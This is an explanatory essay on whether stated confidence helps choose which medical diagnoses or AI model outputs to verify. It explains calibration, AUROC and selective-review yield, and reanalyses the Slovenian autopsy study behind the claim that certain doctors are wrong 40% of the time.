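# Expert confidence as a guide to which diagnoses and AI outputs to check

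## Confidence, accuracy and the choice of what to check

Checking by confidence means verifying an expert's judgements only where the expert admits doubt. For example, a hospital asks for a second opinion on the cases its doctors call uncertain, and a company that runs an AI system sends the least confident answers to a person and releases the rest. People work this way because checking takes time and money, and because those who receive expert judgements usually can't tell good ones from bad ones but can see how sure the expert is. Confidence here means how likely an expert or an AI system rates its own answer to be right, expressed as a number, a rating or a word such as "certain".

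Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 diagnoses a month and can verify only 100 of them, which is its checking budget. It could choose the 100 at random (a random audit) or check the 100 made with the least confidence. Checking the least confident diagnoses finds more errors on average than a random audit only if wrong diagnoses tend to be made with less confidence than right ones. Even then, the clinic would not check confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence.

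It is hard to settle how much that omission matters while people conflate two claims. The first is that confident experts are often wrong. In a much-repeated version, doctors who are certain of a diagnosis are wrong 40% of the time. The second is that confidence carries no information about error. The first can be true even if the second is false, so a checker needs to know which of them the evidence supports. This requires a way to establish afterwards who was right, and a few measures that distinguish the two claims.

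### Finding out who was right

To score a judgement, researchers need a reference standard, an independent finding that they take as the truth. Those who study doctors mainly use autopsies and vignettes (written patient cases with a known diagnosis).

Autopsy studies compare a pathologist's findings with the diagnoses clinicians made before the patient died. Researchers commonly sort the disagreements by the Goldman criteria, in which Classes I and II are the major discrepancies, as *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* explains. Class I covers missed diagnoses that would probably have changed the patient's treatment and outcome if doctors had made them before death.

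Autopsy comes closer than any other standard to a final answer about why a patient died, but few patients have one. *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, a review that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned in 2002, reports that the American autopsy rate fell from 40–50% of deaths to under 6% (excluding forensic cases) in 1994. The decline has continued, and Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the gap*, put the current rate below 5% of inpatient deaths at most institutions. At their teaching hospital in El Paso, Texas, the rate fell from 3.9% in 2019 to 0.57% in 2025, when the hospital carried out four autopsies.

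The few patients who are autopsied are not a random sample. If doctors request autopsies mostly for cases that puzzled them, autopsied patients will show more errors than the rest. The AHRQ reviewers tried to estimate the size of this effect by regression across studies. For 2000, they estimated that autopsies would find major errors in 8.0% of cases if every death were autopsied and in 22.8% if only 5% were. The same care can therefore produce a measured error rate nearly three times as high, depending on which patients are autopsied.

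The same review describes other limits of the autopsy. Pathologists remain unsure of the principal diagnosis in 1–5% of technically adequate autopsies, and in some kinds of case, such as deaths around birth, the reported figure is as high as 40%. The reviewers found only one small study of whether pathologists agree with each other. Judging from related work on medical error, they expected agreement on what counts as a diagnostic error to be "fair to moderate at best". A mismatch between the doctor's diagnosis and the autopsy is not always a mistake, since some diseases present so oddly that no reasonable doctor would have caught them. An autopsy series also includes only patients who died, and none of those whom the same doctors diagnosed correctly and sent home, so its error rate is not the error rate of the doctors' work as a whole.

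Vignettes avoid the selection problem, because every doctor sees the same cases and the researchers know the answer in advance. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* illustrates the usual method. Board-certified internists wrote 25 cases from real patients or from earlier studies. Two internists prepared each case, the others validated it, and all the cases contained enough information to reach the most likely diagnosis. Scoring still takes some judgement. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave twelve cases to 69 trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Two experienced practitioners marked each answer as right, partly right or wrong without knowing which experimental group it came from, and they agreed closely before any discussion.

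Written cases are less realistic than clinical practice. A case that already contains everything the doctor needs leaves out part of the doctor's work, because in a clinic someone must decide which questions to ask. *Surveys in clinical research* lists further weaknesses: the information is summarised, standardised and static, and readers can interpret it differently. Kuhn and colleagues add that wrong answers had no consequences for their trainees or for any patient.

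How closely doctors' scores on written cases match their conduct with patients is unsettled. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) reported a comparison in which the same physicians scored 73 out of 100 for quality of care with trained actors posing as patients, 68 on written versions of the cases and 63 when assessors used medical records. Vignettes therefore seem to slightly understate the quality of care. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* suggests the opposite, citing growing evidence that doctors do less for real patients than they say they would for hypothetical ones. Because both sources concern quality of care, they don't show whether a doctor's confidence is the same on paper as at the bedside, which a checker would want to know.

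Researchers have no common way of recording confidence. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. Some of the studies asked doctors for a number from 0 to 100. One offered the words "unknown", "suspected", "probable" and "certain". Another counted estimates of 20% or less, or 80% or more, as certainty. Words like "suspected" and "probable" have no agreed numerical values, but a checker needs only their order.

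### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Overconfidence is a form of poor calibration in which average stated confidence is higher than the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the stated percentages are accurate. Psychologists make the same distinction in different terms. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and over- or underconfidence "metacognitive bias", and they complain that researchers often conflate the two when interpreting data.

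A reporter can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose Ada and Ben each give 100 answers and get 80 right. Ada reports 80% confidence every time. Ben reports 70% whenever he is right and 60% whenever he is wrong.

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help someone choose which of her answers to check, because it is the same for all 100. Ben is badly calibrated, since all his 60% answers are wrong and all his 70% answers are right. Yet a checker who verifies the twenty answers he marks at 60% finds every mistake he made.

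The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one carries more confidence, with ties counting half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

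where C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and C⁻ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones there are 1,600 possible pairs. All of Ada's are ties, so she scores 0.5. Ben wins every pair and scores 1.

When doctors can label a diagnosis only "certain" or "uncertain", the formula simplifies. Let H be the share of right diagnoses that they called certain, and F the share of wrong diagnoses that they called certain. Then AUROC = ½ (1 + H − F). If doctors called wrong diagnoses certain as often as right ones, H equals F and the AUROC is 0.5, regardless of how often they chose "certain" overall.

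For calibration the most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. In the notation used below, group k has nₖ of the N answers, an average confidence fₖ and a share right aₖ:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − fₖ|

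Ada's ECE is 0. Ben's is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is very bad. But ECE depends on how wide the groups are. If Ben's 60% and 70% ratings go into a single group, his average confidence is 68% and he is right 80% of the time, so his ECE drops to 0.12 even though his answers and ratings are the same.

The Brier score tries to capture both properties in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence f and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

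Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − y)²

Fleming and Lau set out how the meteorological statistician Allan Murphy split it into three parts. With a for the overall share right, and each group holding answers of the same stated confidence, the split is

Brier = a(1 − a) + Σ (nₖ / N)(fₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)²

The first term depends only on how often the answers are right. The second is the calibration error, this time squared. The third is resolution, which is how much the groups differ in how often they are right. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better. For Ada the sum is 0.16 + 0 − 0 = 0.16. For Ben it is 0.16 + 0.144 − 0.16 = 0.144. The two scores are nearly equal, although Ada's confidence is useless for choosing what to check and Ben's is ideal.

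| | Ada: always 80% | Ben: 70% if right, 60% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 68% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers | 4 of 20, on average | 20 of 20 |

Resolution alone is not a safe substitute for the AUROC, because it ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that forecasts that are the exact reverse of the truth get the maximum resolution. Someone who said 0% whenever they were right and 100% whenever they were wrong would also have maximum resolution, but their AUROC would be 0, and anyone who checked only their low-confidence answers would miss every error.

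Ben is underconfident on average, but overconfidence doesn't harm discrimination either. Fleming and Lau describe a quiz-taker who is 90% confident in each right answer and 80% confident in each wrong one, and who is right only 60% of the time. Her average confidence is 86%, 26 points above her accuracy, but her AUROC is still 1.

Real confidence ratings are less clear-cut. The trainees in the study by Kuhn and colleagues rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and the researchers converted the ratings to the same scale as the accuracy marks. On that scale the trainees were overconfident by 0.18, where 1 would be complete overestimation. They were also more confident when right, with an average rating of 6.2 against 5.2 when wrong. Another equally reasonable conversion would have given a different number from 0.18, but the order of the ratings does not depend on the conversion. A one-point gap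 between averages leaves room for a lot of overlap, so someone using these ratings to choose what to check would do better than chance but still miss many errors.

The difference between Ada and Ben also appears in working systems. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) tested ways of improving an AI system's confidence on multiple-choice medical questions. One method, a verification step, reduced calibration error by moving all the confidence scores closer to the system's actual accuracy. But AUROC fell by 0.018 to 0.064 on three of the four question sets, which made the system a little more like Ada. Someone who saw only the calibration figures would have called the change an improvement, and for some purposes it was.

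Choosing which answers to check first is not among those purposes. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) makes this point formally. A checker who can make only a fixed number of checks takes the lowest-ranked answers, so changing the numbers without changing their order does not change which answers are checked. For example, Ben's 60 and 70 could become 0 and 100, or 1 and 2. Ada uses only one number, so no such change can rank her answers.

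Calibration matters when deciding whether an answer is worth checking at all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that review is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds the sum of the chance that an error survives the review and the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. Applying this rule requires an accurate probability, but a good ranking is enough to choose which 100 of 1,000 diagnoses to check.

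### The share of errors found

The AUROC covers the whole ranking, but a checker who can check only a few outputs uses only the bottom of it. A more direct measure is the share of all errors found by checking the least confident x% of outputs. A random audit of x% finds x% of the errors on average, so the baseline needs no experiment. If checking the least confident 10% finds 30% of the errors, that is three times the average yield of a random audit, whereas finding only 10% would mean that confidence did not help.

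The same measure fixes how many errors slip through. Write e for the error rate across all outputs, b for the fraction checked and R for the share of errors found. Gulati and Wunder show that the error rate among the unchecked outputs is

e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

If the error rate is 14%, checking a random tenth of cases leaves an average error rate of 14% among the rest. If the checked tenth contains 30% of the errors, the rate among the rest falls to 10.9%.

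Gulati and Wunder applied the measure to three small open AI models working through two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder ones). After each answer, the model judged whether its solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" served as its confidence. The table gives the share of errors in the least confident 5% of answers. The last column is calculated by division. If half of all answers are wrong, checking 5% of them can find at most about a tenth of the errors.

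| Model and problems | Answers wrong | AUROC | Errors found by checking 5% | Most that any ranking could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 26.3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 30.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 12.0% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 20.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 15.7% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 8.0% | 10% |

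In every row, the share of errors found is between 1.6 and 6 times the 5% that a random audit would find. The two Llama rows have nearly the same AUROC but different yields, and much of the difference in yield comes from the ceiling. It therefore makes little sense to compare the share of errors found between two groups whose error rates differ widely. Task difficulty can also affect the AUROC. Fleming and Lau note that people generally discriminate better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a higher AUROC may reflect easier questions more than better self-knowledge.

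Gulati and Wunder also trained a separate classifier, or probe, to predict errors from the models' internal activity, and one of their comparisons shows why the AUROC can mislead a checker. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K the probe scored 0.858 and the model's own judgement 0.873, a difference too small to tell from chance. At a 5% budget the probe found 40.2% of the errors and the model's own judgement 30.8%. The explanation lies in an exact relation that they prove. Average the share of errors found over every possible budget, from nothing to everything, and the result is

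e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

The AUROC gives performance when 80% of cases are checked as much weight as performance when 5% are checked, but hardly anyone who uses confidence to choose which cases to check can check 80% of them.

A middling AUROC is less useful in practice than it looks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates an AI model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among released answers to 5% by withholding the low-confidence ones, its operator would also have to withhold 52% of the correct answers.

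### Why a reliable group can hold most of the errors

If the doctors in the earlier clinic example call 800 of their 1,000 diagnoses certain and 200 uncertain, and 10% of the certain ones and 30% of the uncertain ones are wrong, there are 80 errors among the certain diagnoses and 60 among the uncertain ones. The certain diagnoses therefore contain 57% of all the errors, even though an uncertain diagnosis is three times as likely to be wrong.

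The certain group has most of the errors only because it is larger. This happens whenever the ratio of the certain group's size to the uncertain group's is larger than the ratio of the uncertain group's error rate to the certain group's. Here the certain group is four times as large, and the uncertain group's error rate is only three times as high. The same can happen when the gap in reliability is much wider. If 5% of 900 certain diagnoses and 40% of 100 uncertain ones are wrong, the uncertain diagnoses are eight times as likely to be wrong, but the certain group still has 45 errors to the uncertain group's 40.

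Suppose the clinic in the original example can check 200 diagnoses and uses every check on the uncertain ones. It finds 60 of the 140 errors, or 43%, whereas a random audit of the same size would find 20%. The other 80 patients have a wrong diagnosis that the clinic will never check if it keeps working this way. The AUROC in this example is 0.63. If the clinic could check 500 diagnoses, it would have to choose the extra 300 at random from the certain ones, because a two-word scale doesn't rank diagnoses that have the same label.

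Either half of this arithmetic can mislead when quoted alone. People who hear only that most errors came with certainty may conclude that certainty means nothing, even though diagnoses made with certainty were two-thirds less likely to be wrong. If they hear only that these diagnoses were right 90% of the time, they may stop checking them and miss most of the errors. Some evaluations of AI systems guard against this by reporting two figures together. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, gives both the AUROC of confidence and the share of errors made at 90% confidence or more.

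The error rate among doctors who were certain, whether 10% or 40%, is not enough to establish whether certainty was a useful guide. Readers also need the error rate among doctors who were *not* certain and the number of cases in each group.

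## The autopsy study behind the claim that certain doctors are wrong 40% of the time

The 40% figure comes from a single intensive care unit in Slovenia. The researchers also recorded how often the less certain diagnoses were wrong and how many patients were in each group, so their data are relevant both to the claim that confident doctors are often wrong and to the claim that doctors' confidence is unrelated to how likely they are to be wrong.

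Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies*, reviewed the records of patients who died in 1998 and 1999 in an 11-bed medical unit at the general hospital in Celje. The unit treated 1,331 patients in those two years, and 270 of them died. Pathologists autopsied 126 of those who died, nearly half, which is a much larger share than most American hospitals autopsy today.

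The study used three levels of diagnostic certainty: complete certainty, minor uncertainty and major uncertainty. A panel of three intensive care specialists also assigned each patient to one of three classes based on the autopsy findings. In some patients, the autopsy confirmed the clinical diagnosis. In others, it revealed a new diagnosis that probably would not have changed the treatment or the outcome. In the rest, it revealed a new diagnosis that probably would have changed both. These were treatable errors, roughly equivalent to Class I of the Goldman criteria.

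The article's abstract gives rates by level of certainty only for the treatable errors, which were 8.7% with complete certainty, 10.0% with minor doubt and 10.5% with major doubt. The researchers concluded that "no level of clinical diagnostic certainty could predict the pathological findings", which looks reasonable from those three rates alone. But their meeting abstract about the same 126 patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), also gives the other findings by level. Autopsies fully confirmed 60.3% of the completely certain diagnoses, 40.0% of those with minor doubt and 34.2% of those with major doubt.

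### Rebuilding the table

Neither abstract gives the number of patients behind each percentage, but only one set of whole numbers fits them all. For example, 34.2%, 55.3% and 10.5% are 13, 21 and 4 patients out of 38. The table below uses counts reconstructed this way.

| Certainty before death | Patients | Fully correct | New diagnosis, treatment probably unchanged | Treatable error | Any error |
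|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58 | 35 (60%) | 18 (31%) | 5 (9%) | 23 (40%) |
| Minor doubt | 30 | 12 (40%) | 15 (50%) | 3 (10%) | 18 (60%) |
| Major doubt | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 (55%) | 4 (11%) | 25 (66%) |
| All | 126 | 60 (48%) | 54 (43%) | 12 (10%) | 66 (52%) |

The totals for the three classes of finding match those in the meeting abstract, but the group sizes differ slightly. The abstract puts 24.6% of patients in the middle group and 29.4% in the most doubtful one, which would be 31 and 37 patients, whereas the other percentages require 30 and 38. The researchers also printed 5 out of 58 as 8.7% instead of 8.6%. Both discrepancies are too small to affect the results below.

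The famous 40% figure, in the last column, comes from the 23 of 58 completely certain diagnoses that counted as wrong. Because there were so few patients, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 28% to 53%). The two figures beneath it, which are rarely quoted with it, show that 60% of diagnoses made with minor doubt and 66% of those made with major doubt counted as wrong.

### How well certainty marked the errors

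Pairing each of the 60 correct diagnoses with each of the 66 incorrect ones gives 3,960 pairs. Doctors were more certain of the correct diagnosis in 1,805 pairs and equally certain of both in 1,346. These ties make up a third of the pairs because the scale has only three steps. The resulting AUROC is 0.63, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When the tied pairs are excluded, doctors were more certain of the correct diagnosis 69% of the time.

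Choosing which patients to review by how doubtful their diagnoses were would have helped a second team only modestly, even if the team could have found before death everything the pathologists found afterwards. If it had reviewed only the 68 patients whose diagnoses carried some doubt, or 54% of the total, it would have found 43 of the 66 errors, or 65%. A random audit of the same size would have found about 36. If the team had time only for the 38 patients with major doubt, it would have found 25 errors, compared with about 20 in a random audit. Selecting patients by doubt would therefore have found a fifth to a quarter more errors than a random audit, but reviewing all 68 would still have missed the 23 errors among the other patients.

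The researchers themselves marked the difference in correct diagnoses as "ns", meaning not statistically significant. The rebuilt table allows a check. The standard method for a table of counts is the chi-square test, which compares each observed count O with the count E that one would expect if certainty and accuracy were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Across all patients, 47.6% of diagnoses were fully correct. If certainty made no difference, we would expect about 27.6 correct diagnoses in the completely certain group, 14.3 in the middle group and 18.1 in the most doubtful group. The actual numbers were 35, 12 and 13. A chi-squared test comparing the actual and expected numbers of correct and incorrect diagnoses gives a statistic of 7.2. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the difference is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

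The "ns" may come from a test of the whole three-by-three table, with treatable and other errors in separate columns. Separating them raises the statistic only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.5, but doubles the degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways the table could differ from expectation) from two to four, so the p-value rises to about 0.11. Comparing the groups two at a time could also have produced the "ns". After the usual corrections for small samples and three comparisons, even the widest gap, between complete certainty and major doubt, has a p-value of about 0.065.

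A test for trend addresses a checker's main question, which is whether errors become more common as certainty falls, and it gives p ≈ 0.01. But choosing a test after seeing the data makes a significant result easier to find, so this p-value deserves limited weight. The size of the gap is more informative than any of the p-values. Completely certain diagnoses were fully correct 60% of the time and the rest 37% of the time, a difference of 24 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 41). These data are hard to reconcile with certainty being useless as a guide to error in general, but they don't show whether it was a good guide or a weak one.

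### What twelve treatable errors can establish

A hospital will care most about the treatable errors, but the doctors' confidence was barely better than chance at identifying them (AUROC 0.53). Reviewing the 68 doubtful cases would have found 7 of the 12 treatable errors, while a random audit of 68 cases would have found 6 or 7.

There were only 12 treatable errors, too few to tell whether doctors' certainty helps to find them. The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.36, which would make certainty misleading, to 0.69, which would make it a better guide to treatable errors than it appears to have been to errors of all kinds. Treatable errors were 1.2 times as common among doubtful diagnoses as among completely certain ones, but the interval for this ratio runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

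The difference would have been significant on a simple chi-square test only if at least ten of the twelve treatable errors had been among the doubtful diagnoses. If doubtful diagnoses were twice as likely to involve a treatable error, about eight of the twelve would be among them on average, so the study would usually have missed the effect. If they were three times as likely, the expected number would still be only about nine.

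The result also depends on a few judgements by the panel about whether an earlier diagnosis would probably have changed the patient's treatment, and specialists can disagree about that. If the panel had judged two of the five treatable errors in the completely certain group differently, that group's rate would have fallen from 8.6% to 5.2%, and doubtful diagnoses would have been twice as likely as completely certain ones to involve a treatable error. The three nearly equal percentages in the article's abstract are therefore weak evidence that certainty and treatable error were unrelated.

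These results are better evidence that doctors could be certain and still be wrong. Of the 58 patients whose doctors were completely certain of the diagnosis, five, or about one in twelve, had a condition that was missed and could probably have been treated. The interval around that rate is wide, roughly 4% to 19%, but even 4% is too high for a hospital to treat certainty as a reason to stop looking. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would have missed all five errors.

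### What counted as wrong

For 18 (78%) of the 23 errors behind the 40% figure, the panel judged that the new diagnosis would probably not have changed the treatment. These errors were less serious than the ones people probably imagine when they hear that doctors were wrong 40% of the time, in which patients are treated for the wrong disease.

The meeting abstract defines both kinds of error by the discovery of a "new active diagnosis", so an error did not have to mean that the original diagnosis was false. On that wording, a patient whose fatal heart attack the doctors had recognised could count as an error if the pathologist also found an unsuspected cancer. This matters for calibration too, because a doctor can be completely certain about the heart attack, and right about it, without claiming to know everything else that was wrong with the patient.

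Comparison with other hospitals also suggests that the definition was broad, and that Celje was an ordinary unit whose researchers counted many lesser findings. *Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*, a systematic review of 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period, reports a median major error rate of 23.5%, with a range of 4.1% to 49.8%. Autopsies at Celje found a new diagnosis in 52% of patients, which is above that range, but the unit's rate of treatable errors was 9.5%, almost the same as the review's median of 9.0%.

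*The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002), the review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality discussed earlier, fits this reading. It includes the Celje study in its table of treatable errors, at 9.5% (interval 5.2% to 16.4%), but not in its table of major errors.

A later study from a different Slovenian unit, Podbregar's *A triad algorithm for analysing individual ante- and post-mortem findings*, found much lower error rates. It examined 170 autopsies from a 14-bed university intensive care unit between 2007 and 2009, using modified Goldman criteria. Class I errors occurred in 2.4% of patients and Class II errors, which are major but would probably not have changed the outcome, in 9.4%. The hospital, years and criteria all differed from those of the Celje study, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definition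 of error. But the difference is a reason not to apply the 40% figure to doctors in general.

The choice of which patients to autopsy also limits how widely the figure applies. Autopsied patients at Celje were younger than the others who died, at 66.6 years on average against 72.7, and tended to have spent less time in the unit. Doubt about the diagnosis also made an autopsy more likely, at least for some patients. Of the 16 who died with no chronic disease and a diagnosis in major doubt, 15 had an autopsy.

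This selection raises the error rate for the whole sample, because doubtful diagnoses were wrong more often. Its effect on the 40% error rate for certain diagnoses is harder to judge. If doctors requested autopsies on apparently settled cases mainly when something seemed odd, the true rate among all certain diagnoses would be below 40%. If they requested them routinely, 40% might be about right for patients who died. Either way, the figure excludes the 1,061 patients who left the unit alive.

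### How the figure spread

Of the completely certain diagnoses, 60.3% proved fully correct. The remainder is the 40% error rate, which neither abstract states. Eta Berner and Mark Graber popularized that figure in their widely cited 2008 review, *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine*. They wrote that physicians at the unit were asked how certain they were, that error rates were "essentially identical" at all three levels of certainty, and that the completely certain clinicians were wrong 40% of the time.

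Those last two statements use different definitions of error. The rates were nearly identical only for treatable errors, at 9%, 10% and 11%. The 40% figure counts every new diagnosis, and by that definition the rates were 40%, 60% and 66%. Someone who reads the two statements together will naturally but wrongly assume that the doubtful doctors were also wrong about 40% of the time, and that a doctor's certainty was therefore no guide to whether the diagnosis was right.

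The claim then reached a far larger audience through *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He repeats the 40% figure in a chapter about optimism, as evidence that overconfidence "appears to be endemic in medicine". He does not name the Slovenian study, and his endnote for the quotation cites Berner and Graber. He also leaves out the other two levels of certainty.

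The omission does little harm to Kahneman's own argument, which is about overconfidence. Someone who is completely certain should almost never be wrong. If the doctors were certain of the same thing that the panel scored, being right 60% of the time is very poor calibration. Even when only treatable errors are counted, just 91% of the completely certain diagnoses were free of them. Kahneman did not claim that doubtful diagnoses were just as good, but readers can't tell from his book whether they were.

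In the book, Kahneman follows the 40% figure with a remark that people see it as a weakness for clinicians to appear unsure. An endnote credits the remark to a different article, by Pat Croskerry and Geoff Norman. Financial Advisor's *Bias Blindness and How We Truly Think*, a condensed excerpt from the book, introduces the same remark with "As the researchers noted" and has no endnotes, so the remark wrongly appears to come from the team that carried out the autopsy study.

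### Whose certainty it was

In their two summaries of the study, the researchers don't say who rated the certainty of each diagnosis, or when. Both summaries describe a retrospective review of medical and pathological records. In the meeting abstract, the researchers also say that the diagnosis before death came from the medical records, and they identify the panel that classified the errors. The summaries therefore don't establish that physicians were asked how certain they were, as Berner and Graber wrote, or that they "reported their confidence", as Kahneman wrote.

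The description fits several ways of rating certainty. Doctors might have noted their certainty while the patient was alive, and the researchers might have copied it from the file. The treating doctors might have rated it later from memory. Or reviewers might have read each file after the patient's death and judged how secure the diagnosis looked. Only the first method would record the confidence that a colleague or relative could have acted on at the time. With the others, a rater who already knew the autopsy result might have remembered or seen more doubt in the cases where the diagnosis was wrong, which would make certainty look more informative than it was.

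The meeting abstract calls the top level "complete ('golden standard') certainty". In medicine, a gold standard is the best available test for a disease, so the phrase may mean that this level was for diagnoses that a definitive test had confirmed. If so, the three levels ranked the strength of the evidence in the file, and a diagnosis that a doctor felt sure of without such a test would have been placed lower. The 40% would then show how often an autopsy adds something to a well-documented case, although almost everyone quotes it as the error rate of doctors who feel certain.

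## What other autopsy studies found about certain and uncertain diagnoses

Decades before the Celje study, other researchers had recorded how sure doctors were of their diagnoses and then compared those diagnoses with the autopsy findings. Shojania and colleagues' 2002 review lists seven such studies, which cover deaths between 1959 and 1985. Five of the seven compare error rates between more and less certain diagnoses, and in all five the doctors were wrong less often when they were more certain.

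The oldest of the five comparisons, *Accuracy of certification of cause of death* (Heasman and Lipworth, 1966), surveyed 75 hospitals in England and Wales in 1959. *Diagnostic errors discovered at autopsy* (Britton, 1974) studied 400 consecutive deaths, 383 of them with an autopsy, in a Swedish department of internal medicine. *A prospective study of 1152 hospital autopsies* (Cameron and McGoogan, 1981) compared death certificates with autopsy findings in the South Lothian district of Scotland. The same researchers ran a smaller study at an Edinburgh teaching hospital in 1978. In the fifth comparison, Boers and colleagues followed a year of deaths in internal medicine at Leiden University Hospital in the Netherlands.

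| Place and period | Autopsies (share of deaths) | Wrong when most certain | Wrong when less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1959 | 75 hospitals | 16% | Higher, rising as certainty fell |
| Sweden, 1970–71 | 383 (96%) | 15% under age 70, 34% over 70 | Over a third |
| South Lothian, 1975–77 | 1,152 (25%) | About 25% | Over 39% |
| Edinburgh, 1978 | 154 (64%) | 10% | Over 15% |
| Leiden, 1984 | 133 (47%) | 4% | 15% if "probable", 46% if "uncertain" |

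The "over" figures follow from the overall error rates. In South Lothian, for example, autopsies did not confirm the main cause of death in 39% of all cases. If the most certain diagnoses were wrong about 25% of the time, the others must have been wrong more than 39% of the time.

The highest level of certainty in Sweden and South Lothian was "fairly certain", which is weaker than the "certain" of the Leiden doctors. A doctor who is fairly certain and wrong a quarter of the time is overconfident, but less so than one who claims complete certainty and is wrong as often. Even so, Cameron and McGoogan report that confidence in the main diagnosis bore a "fairly close relationship" to how often the autopsy confirmed it.

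Besides the doctor's certainty, a checker could have used the patient's age and the type of disease, both in the patient's file, to judge how likely a diagnosis was to be wrong. In Britton's study, confident diagnoses were more than twice as likely to be wrong in patients over 70 as in younger ones. Autopsies contradicted the diagnosis in 30% of all cases, and doctors had made no definite diagnosis in another 13%, so about 34% of the definite diagnoses were wrong. A confident diagnosis in an older patient was therefore no more likely to be right than the average definite diagnosis. Britton also found that cancer diagnoses were seldom wrong, whereas in South Lothian diagnoses were wrong more often than right for infections and for strokes and other disorders of the brain's blood supply.

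### What the Leiden numbers refer to

The Leiden study is the only one of the five with a published error rate for each level of certainty, and its gap between levels is the widest. But the review lists 185 certain, 54 probable and 50 uncertain cases, and it isn't obvious how these 289 cases fit with the 133 patients who had an autopsy.

The doctors may have rated everyone who died, with or without an autopsy. If 133 autopsies were 47% of deaths, there were between 280 and 286 deaths, which is close to 289 but not equal to it. If they did rate everyone, the three error rates would describe only the patients in each group who had an autopsy, and the review doesn't give the number of those patients. Or the 289 may be diagnoses, a little over two for each patient who had an autopsy.

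The review also reports major errors in 41% of the Leiden autopsies, or about 55 patients. The three rates give fewer errors than that on either reading. Applied to 289 diagnoses, they give about 38. If each patient had one rating, they give only about 32, even if every uncertain and probable case was autopsied. The 41% must include errors that are missing from the breakdown by certainty, most likely diseases that no doctor had named and so no doctor had rated.

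This leaves the size of the effect somewhat uncertain, but not its direction. If the 289 are diagnoses, the AUROC is about 0.81, and checking only the 50 uncertain ones, 17% of the total, would find 23 of the 38 errors. If they are patients, and everyone with an uncertain diagnosis had an autopsy but only 29 of those with a certain diagnosis did, the AUROC is about 0.75. Both AUROCs are well above the 0.63 from Celje.

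### Doubting a diagnosis and expecting a surprise

Two results seem to contradict this. In 1984–85 Landefeld and colleagues studied 233 autopsies, 175 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and 58 at Emerson Hospital, a community hospital in Concord, Massachusetts. Doctors judged in advance how likely each autopsy was to reveal something unexpected. According to Shojania and colleagues, the doctors' judgements were not significantly related to whether the pathologists made a major unexpected finding.

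That null result deserves some weight, because the study would almost certainly have detected a strong ability to predict surprises, though it could have missed a weak one. The error rates for the two hospitals imply about 59 major findings. With that many, a study would reach significance about 80% of the time if the doctors' predictions had an AUROC of about 0.62.

In the 1978 Edinburgh study, researchers tried to obtain an autopsy for every death in a group of hospital units, which raised the rate to about 65% from the usual 30%. They also asked the doctors which autopsies they would normally have requested. The share of discrepancies was almost the same in those cases as in the rest. Yet the doctors made fewer errors when they were confident. Autopsies failed to confirm 10% of the main diagnoses they considered certain, compared with 15% of all main diagnoses.

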